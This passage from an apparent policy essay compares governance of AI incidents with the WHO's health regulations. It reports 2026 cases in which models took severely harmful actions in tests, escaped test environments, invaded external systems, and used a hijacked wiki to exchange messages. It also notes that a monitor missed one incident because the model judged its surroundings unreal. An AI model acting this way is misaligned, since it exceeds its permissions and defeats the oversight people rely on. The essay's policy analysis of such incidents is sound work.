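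Anthropic studied the same three incidents both times, but in July it relied heavily on what the models wrote about their beliefs. For the later assessment, it reran parts of the most worrying incident with clearer signs that the internet was real. The model mostly continued, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic also examined the model's internal activity, which gave only weak evidence. It has since agreed to an independent investigation by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models.

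Repeating an incident under controlled conditions also may not show how a model would behave in the real world. In Anthropic's simulation, the model from that incident took severely harmful actions about 80 percent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 percent of the time. But the newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so nobody can be sure that they would act the same way on the real internet. The records can also mislead. One monitoring system would have missed the incident because the model's written reasoning led it to classify everything as unreal.

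Officials would also disagree about severity. The OECD's automated monitor produced two entries on the Meta case. *Meta AI Model Causes Security Breach During Testing* (2026) states that no damage occurred, while *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026) classes the event as harm to property and disruption of operations. Neither entry is an official OECD judgment, but two national officials reading the same news could easily differ in the same way.

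These problems are worse for a declaration than for a notification. Under the health rules, an unknown cause counts toward the duty to report. Arnold and Llerena argue for the same approach to AI, because a report is meant to produce the information a diagnosis needs. They think American state laws may not have covered the Hugging Face case, partly because deception by a model is hard to prove.

Some harms have no start date. Bollinger and colleagues describe an institution that properly deploys an AI system and finds it useful. Its staff check the results less carefully, and the system gradually takes over decisions that nobody meant to give it. The time limits in Annex 2 run from an event, so they would never start in this case. The WHO's standing recommendations, made for lasting risks, are a better model for such cases.

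### Mengesha's three differences

Mengesha names three ways in which AI is harder to govern than nuclear safety, cybersecurity or pandemics.

AI harms have unclear boundaries. If a cyberattack disabled the safety procedures of a biological laboratory, for example, both cybersecurity and health officials would have a claim to the case. Health law once had a similar problem, when its short list of diseases left out AIDS and SARS, and solved it with a definition that covers any cause. An AI treaty could do the same, but its threshold would be vaguer and leave more to the judgment of whoever applies it.

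Learning from experience may be too dangerous. Governments improved the health rules after SARS, influenza and Ebola, but people died each time. An AI disaster might be worse and leave less time to correct mistakes. Mengesha's point is serious, and the incidents of 2026 only partly answer it. Companies did learn from small failures when OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic's search. But a small accident in a test may not resemble the failure that causes a catastrophe.

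The older systems also built trust over decades, whereas Mengesha thinks AI governance must be ready before the shock that would normally prompt it. Chesterman doubts that governments act this early. Major international institutions have followed disasters, as the United Nations followed the Second World War, although he acknowledges that the treaty to protect the ozone layer came about quickly.

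The history of the Regulations gives some support to both. Their revision stalled until SARS, but years of preparatory work then allowed governments to adopt the new rules within two years of the outbreak.

### The deadlock between governments

Wilkinson and colleagues, writing for Chatham House in March 2026, blame the lack of international rules on the interests of the leading powers. The United States can regulate its own companies and sees no reason to accept limits from abroad. China cannot accept checks that would give outsiders access to confidential model weights and training methods. Both hope far more capable AI will give them an advantage no rival could match.

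Other governments are not pushing hard in the opposite direction. In this account, Britain is seeking American investment, the European Union has shifted its attention from safety to competitiveness, and many developing countries care more about access to AI. International organizations lack technical staff and enforcement powers. Wilkinson and colleagues therefore expect rapid progress only when the consequences of doing nothing become too serious to ignore.

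This is a strong argument against an agency that would inspect developers or limit what they build, but a weaker one against a duty to notify. The Regulations give the WHO no right of entry, and a notice that a model had escaped its test environment would not have to include the model's weights. China's objection to inspections would not apply to such a duty, though the American objection still would. The United States has rejected the amended health rules and left the WHO, so it is unlikely to welcome a similar duty for its most valuable industry.

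The deadlock may have eased a little since March. Chesterman notes that by the middle of the year, cybersecurity worries were showing signs of changing governments' calculations after Anthropic previewed its Claude Mythos model. The NSA's reviews and the European Commission's talks with developers are consistent with this, but each involves one government or bloc dealing with companies, and neither required Washington and Beijing to agree.

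### Where AI is easier than disease

Only a handful of companies can build the most advanced AI models, whereas an outbreak can begin in any village. Bollinger and colleagues add that an agent as capable as these models has to send each step of its reasoning through one of a few cloud providers. They consider this traffic the most reliable place to look for a system beyond human control. Monitoring this traffic becomes less useful as people run capable models on their own machines, where outsiders can see much less.

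AI incidents also leave far better records than disease outbreaks. Anthropic could search its logs for what its models had done months earlier, whereas nobody can go back and observe the first infections in Wuhan in December 2019. After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. An automatic scan selected 9.2 million of them for closer review by Claude, which found no other case as serious. Developers can also replay an incident with one detail changed, which epidemiologists cannot do with an outbreak.

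Even good records help only if a search finds the relevant ones. Anthropic's first search missed the January incident, which the company found later, when a request for records led it to collect transcripts to share with METR. This is a modest argument for outside review.

Unlike a government facing a virus, a developer can also switch off the source of the danger, at least while it controls the model. Anthropic halted its tests on the day it found the first suspicious transcripts. But once thieves copy a model or its developer publishes the weights, others can run it anywhere. Containment then becomes more like controlling an epidemic, and possibly harder.

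There is also a good case for deciding in advance who is in charge. Mengesha and colleagues point out that disagreement over whether a threshold has been crossed can block joint action, and that states need to know beforehand who will act and with what authority. In their pilot, international joint action and mobilizing institutions ranked near the top under almost every strategy a government might choose. When only measures that would stop a crisis were counted, mobilizing institutions fell almost to zero and containing deployed models came first. Coordination seems to help in most emergencies, but it seems to be enough to end only a few of them.

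In 2026 the companies largely decided for themselves whom to tell. OpenAI, however, filed a formal report with the European Commission about another incident, in which its agents took over a disused German website and used it to exchange messages. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* says the incident happened in the spring and the Commission would not reveal when the report arrived. So the EU has a named recipient for such reports, but the public cannot tell whether the Commission received this one in time.

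### Copying all, some or none of it

None of the proposals for AI copies the whole health arrangement, but the WHO's history offers a case for doing so, because the parts depend on one another. States hid outbreaks under the old rules because neighbors punished those that reported, and the 2014 Ebola declaration did little for West Africa until staff and money arrived. An AI treaty that adopted only the duty to report might fail for the same reasons. The World Internet Conference comes closest to this view, since it wants countries to link their work on testing, verification, incident reporting, joint response and help for states with less capacity.

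The best reply is Chesterman's point that nobody can separate the design of an institution from the distribution of power. A complete plan needs someone with both the means and the motive to carry it out. Governments that will not promise to report accidents are even less likely to pay for an international body to deal with them. The worry about punishment remains, though, so even a small agreement should ensure that a developer or state that reports an accident loses no more than one that stays silent.

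A second option is to copy only notification and declaration. Truby's plan is close to this, though it also includes measures to contain an emergency. Notification would cost little, need no inspectors, and fit the cases of 2026 well. A few governments could also start it among themselves. Arnold and Llerena want the United States and its close allies to exchange selected information about AI incidents, and they note that the EU AI Act already permits such exchanges with countries that sign confidentiality agreements.

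Critics could object that an alarm is useless without anyone to respond, as in 2014. This objection is weaker for AI while developers control their models, because they are the main responders and already have the staff and access they need. It is just as strong for AI once a model has been stolen or its weights are public.

The case for notification is stronger than the case for declaration. Publicly declaring an emergency over a cryptographic weakness could help attackers find it and frighten bank customers before a remedy existed. Even a non-binding announcement can be expensive, as the vaccine contracts of 2009 showed. For many AI incidents, a confidential alert to governments and developers would achieve more than a public declaration.

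The case against the health model starts from the fact that AI is a product made by identifiable companies. Governments can inspect, license or stop a company, which they cannot do to a virus. On this argument, an international body that can only advise is a poor substitute for a national regulator that can give orders. Wilkinson and colleagues lean this way when they prefer the response to the 2008 financial crisis to the WHO's handling of COVID-19. VandeHei, who calls the American handling of the cryptographic findings smart and proactive, describes an agency that can slow a model before its release, and the WHO has no comparable power.

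This argument is persuasive about controlling developers, but it leaves out countries that have no developers. Their governments cannot give orders to a Californian company and have no right to be told what the NSA has learned from it. A national regulator and an international duty to notify would serve different purposes, and a state could have both. When Anthropic found its three incidents, European officials learned of them before the public did. No treaty entitled other governments to the same warning, although anyone in their countries could have downloaded the software.
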